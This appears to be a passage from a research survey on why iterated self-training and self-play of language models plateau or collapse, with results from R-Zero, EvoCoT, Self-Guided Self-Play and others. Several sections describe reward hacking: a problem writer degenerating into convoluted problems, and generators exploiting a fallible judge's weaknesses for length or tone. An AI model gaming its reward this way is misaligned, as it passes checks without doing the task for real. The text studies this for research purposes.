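Even in the best version, the gains became small after about three iterations, and some exploitation remained after four. The plateau is partly a sign of success, because a nearly correct reward model leaves less to fix. Restarting from the same small model also limits how much each policy can improve. In game terms, retraining the judge replaces the fixed payoffs that the convergence proofs need with payoffs closer to what people want.

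### Running out of useful problems

Many methods learn only from problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts include both outcomes with probability

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

The chance that ten attempts at a problem include both a success and a failure is 99.8% if the model solves it half the time, 40% if it solves it 95% of the time, and under 10% if it solves it 99% or 1% of the time. As a model improves, its problems therefore divide into those too easy to learn from and those still too hard.

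Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, tried to avoid this by adding new problems. Their method needs no answer key because the model writes several solutions to each problem and the most common final answer counts as correct. DPO then trains the model towards the solutions that reach that answer. They also train on unfinished solutions, scoring each one by how often the model reaches the majority answer when it continues from there.

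Llama-3.1-8B trained on about 790,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection, divided into five parts, with a new part used in each iteration. In every iteration, Mathstral-7B trained on the same 300,000 problems, which came from a different collection. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a test of competition problems.

| Model | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, new problems each time | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
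| Mathstral-7B, same problems each time | 66.7 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | not run | not run |

Llama kept improving while Mathstral levelled off, as the explanation predicts. But the two runs used different models and data, and the researchers did not restart the Mathstral run with new problems. Llama's gains also shrank, from 0.9 points to 0.4, or about 20 of the test's 5,000 problems. NuminaMath did not help Mathstral, probably because Mathstral's developers had already trained it on that collection. So problems have to be new to the model, not just to the current training run.

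Jiao and colleagues suggest that the labels can also stop improving. For programming problems, their method runs many of the model's programs on invented inputs and takes the most common output as correct. The share of correct test cases rose from 62.7% to 66.8% after one iteration, then stayed there. The number of test cases also matters. With about ten per problem, training raised accuracy on a set of programming problems from 15.4% to 17.4%. When the researchers reduced the number to about five, the average in the original dataset, accuracy after training was 14.8%, lower than before training.

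Another approach is to make the hardest problems usable. In *EvoCoT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts. They showed the model each correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there. If the model could then reach the answer from the reasoning alone, they kept the reasoning for training. During reinforcement learning, the model first saw the question with the full reasoning. They then removed the steps one at a time, starting from the last, until it saw only the question.

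The starting models had already been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so any gain here means that improvement has resumed. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

Progress resumed for one or two iterations and then stopped again. Qwen's final decline means little, because three problems account for more than all of it. Qwen solved one fewer on a 30-problem test and two fewer on a 40-problem test. Llama's decline is more serious, because its score fell from 80.5 to 73.3 on GSM8K, which has over 1,300 problems.

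Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of the problems that stayed unsolved had wrong answer keys. On others, the model rejected the correct answer or paired it with reasoning that led to a different answer. They conclude that the method stops working when a model can't explain an answer even after seeing it. This is plausible but rests on individual cases. One could test it by supplying sound reasoning for those problems and checking whether progress resumes.

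### Models that write their own problems

A model that writes its own problems might never run out. In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, one model writes programming tasks and solves them, and running the code checks the answers. R-Zero, from the same year, starts without any problems and trains one model to write them and another to solve them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, give the main part of the R-Zero writer's reward as

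$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. A question earns 1 if five of ten answers match, 0.4 if eight match and 0 if all ten do. Near-duplicate questions incur a penalty. The solver earns 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 for the rest.

These payoffs do not add to a constant. When $\hat p$ is 0.3, the writer earns 0.6 and the solver averages 0.3, for a total of 0.9. When $\hat p$ is 0.5, the writer earns 1 and the solver averages 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Both players gain from easier questions until $\hat p$ reaches 0.5, and their interests conflict only above that value.

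Absolute Zero comes closer to a zero-sum game. Its writer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so the two players' rewards add to 1, except that both are 0 if the solver never succeeds. Without this exception, the writer's best strategy would be to set impossible problems, and the solver would learn nothing at the equilibrium. But the exception also makes the equilibrium theorems for zero-sum games inapplicable.

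R-Zero's reward is also flawed because $\hat p$ measures agreement, not correctness. A question that leaves out a necessary number might split the solver's answers evenly and earn the question writer full reward, although the solver can learn nothing from it. If the majority answer is wrong, training makes the solver more confident in its mistake, as in other forms of sharpening.

### Adding a guide

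Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that such systems stall because the writer learns to exploit its reward. It makes problems hard by making them long and convoluted, and the solver learns little from them. The paper's method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a guide that scores the quality of each new problem. The writer, solver and guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

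The aim is to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed Lean problems. Each round has four steps:

1. For each problem still unsolved, the writer proposes a related but simpler theorem.
2. The solver attempts every original and new problem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems that it solved in more than half its attempts.
4. The writer trains on a reward equal to a difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score.

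The difficulty score is 1 minus the solver's success rate. It drops to zero if the solver never succeeds or the problem is among the easiest 30% in the round. The guide awards up to 5 points for relevance to the unsolved problem, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary premises, but a very complex conclusion gets zero overall.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, which gives it a difficulty score of 0.75. If the guide gives the theorem 4 points for relevance, 1 for simplicity and 1 for its premises, the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A convoluted theorem with the same success rate gets a reward of 0.

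After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven, because by then the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. Lean ensures that the proofs are correct, but the scores come from the training problems, so they don't show how well the model would prove new theorems.

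A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to both runs and estimated that Self-Guided Self-Play would eventually level off 7% higher. It also solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, although it made about twice as many attempts.

Removing the guide confirmed that the writer degenerates. The new problems began to change after about 4 million attempts, and eventually more than 80% of them required a proof that at least one of several statements was true, compared with under 10% of the original problems. The new problems' conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had more solvable problems to train on than before, but it solved fewer of the original ones.

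However, removing the guide lowered the estimated plateau only from 67.1% to 65.5%. This 1.6-point drop is not large, because the estimate varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data.

Showing the writer the unsolved problems mattered more. When the researchers removed both this and the guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. They also tried freezing the writer, which prevents it from degenerating. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen writer could produce, and the system did worse than with a writer that learned without a guide, even though that writer slowly degenerated.

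The guide also relies on human judgment. Its weights stayed frozen during the run. The researchers had already read problems from a long trial run and refined the guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found.

### Responses that become too alike

Training can make a solver so predictable that it stops learning. Bailey and colleagues replaced their solver's training rule with CISPO, a common type of rule that scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem. The solver's responses quickly lost variety, and its eight attempts at a problem tended to all succeed or all fail. The writer gets no reward in either case, so the writer stopped learning too, and the system did no better than CISPO alone.

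With the original rule, responses stayed varied and both players kept learning. This supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the runs with the two rules also differed in learning rate and training problems. Keeping CISPO and adding a reward for variety would be a cleaner test.

Wang and colleagues ran six self-training methods, including SPIN and R-Zero, for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on MATH rose, levelled off and then fell under all six. They also sampled eight solutions to each of 500 test problems at several points in one run, which was based on R-Zero.

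| Round | Success rate of a single attempt | Solved in at least one of eight attempts | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The number of distinct correct solutions fell partly because fewer solutions were correct, but the correct ones also became less varied. At the peak, about 3.4 of the eight solutions were correct, and 77% of those were distinct. By the last round, 2.3 were correct, and 61% of those were distinct. Variety and accuracy fell together, so these figures can't show which caused the other. Variety had hardly fallen by the fourth round, so its loss fits the later decline better than the plateau.

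Accuracy can also collapse without an opponent, a problem writer or a fallible judge. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5 models on programming problems. The only reward came from a program that tested their code. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps but was near zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several random seeds showed a similar rise and fall.

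Lin attributes the collapse to a narrowing of the policy, but this is an interpretation, because Lin tracked only success rates during training. An unstable training rule would be a simpler explanation. A KL penalty, which should limit drift, did not prevent the collapse. Three 50-step runs ended with success rates of 6% with no penalty, 7% with a fixed penalty and 0% with a penalty designed to increase over successive runs.

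Lin also restarted training from different points in the long run. After 20 more steps, the model from step 50 reached a success rate of 81% and the model from step 150 fell to 0%, but their average success rates over those 20 steps were 27% and 24%. The final figures exaggerate the difference, so they don't prove that a collapsed model can't recover.

Carrying forward the best checkpoint from each short run seemed to help. After ten runs in a row, the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 22.2% with this rule and 11.8% without it. But the comparison used only three seeds with the rule and five without, and the confidence intervals overlap.

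### Measuring what is new

A developer would like to know that progress is about to stop before accuracy falls. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how much new content each round of training data contains. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then test how well it predicts those from the next. If $\bar\ell(D)$ is the average loss per token on dataset $D$ of a model trained on round $t-1$, the "learnable information gain" of round $t$ is

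$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

If the small model fits the previous round's distribution $P_{t-1}$ exactly, this equals

$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1})$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of variety. Suppose one round is half algebra and half geometry, and the next is 90% algebra. The KL term is 0.37 and the change in entropy is −0.37, so the gain is zero. If the rounds came in the opposite order, the gain would be 0.88. The measure therefore gives no credit for narrowing to a subset of what the model already covers. But it can't tell useful novelty from useless novelty, and the convoluted theorems of an unguided writer would count as new when they first appeared.

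In all six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once it had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% for runs that continued. The best possible stopping points would have added less than one percentage point. But stopping early would help no matter what caused the decline, so this doesn't show that a lack of new content was responsible.

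The full method also gives more weight to unfamiliar samples. Wang and colleagues tested each part separately on Qwen3-4B-Base, using the average score on seven mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 50.2 |
| Extra weight on unfamiliar samples | 51.3 |
| Early stopping | 52.5 |
| Both | 53.6 |
| Both, then further training on outside data | 55.7 |

The last row is the most direct evidence that gains can resume after they stop. The model had little left to learn from its own data, but it improved by another two points when trained on outside samples that resembled the problems it got wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether the outside data helped by supplying new problems, better solutions or both.

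Controlling which samples enter training, sometimes called data gating, does not replace a reward based on an outside check. R-Zero's filter keeps questions on which about half the solver's answers agree, so a question can pass even when the majority answer is wrong. A reward based on an outside check isn't enough either, since Lin's models collapsed even though an exact checker determined every reward.

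### Tasks with no exact checker

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Only the evidence on iterated RLHF comes from other tasks, and there a reward model replaced people. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that self-improvement is strongest where a formal checker supplies the signal and weakest where a model assesses itself. This is a correlation across papers that also differ in their models, tasks and budgets.

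Two of the causes, responses losing variety and prompts no longer being useful, should carry over to open-ended tasks because they can occur under any judge. Something similar already happens in self-rewarding models when their chosen and rejected responses become more alike. But the causes are harder to diagnose without a checker, because there is no success rate to show which prompts are too easy or too hard.

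Exploitation of the judge is likely to be worse. Yu and colleagues gave nine judge models 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without written criteria and from 64% to 84% with them, where guessing would give 50%. They picked these comparisons to expose weaknesses, so judges would probably do better on ordinary ones. But training also selects for responses that expose a judge's weaknesses.

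Having a model write the problems adds another risk, because a writer paired with a fallible judge could learn to write prompts that confuse the judge. If the writer earns the most when half the solver's answers pass, a prompt on which the judge's verdict is a coin toss earns full reward. Lean avoids this because it can check a proof of any theorem the writer invents, so a bad problem wastes effort but never leads to reward for a false proof. Bailey and colleagues suggest that imperfect checks may be good enough, since people learn from problems they set themselves. Their experiment used Lean throughout, so it does not test this.

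Showing real examples to the model that writes prompts is one remedy that needs no checker. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of 1,000 generated prompts with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds a set contains. The highest score they report for a model without examples was 12.0, compared with 29.1 when the model drew on an existing dataset. They measured only the prompts, so we don't yet know whether the extra variety would keep a solver improving for longer.
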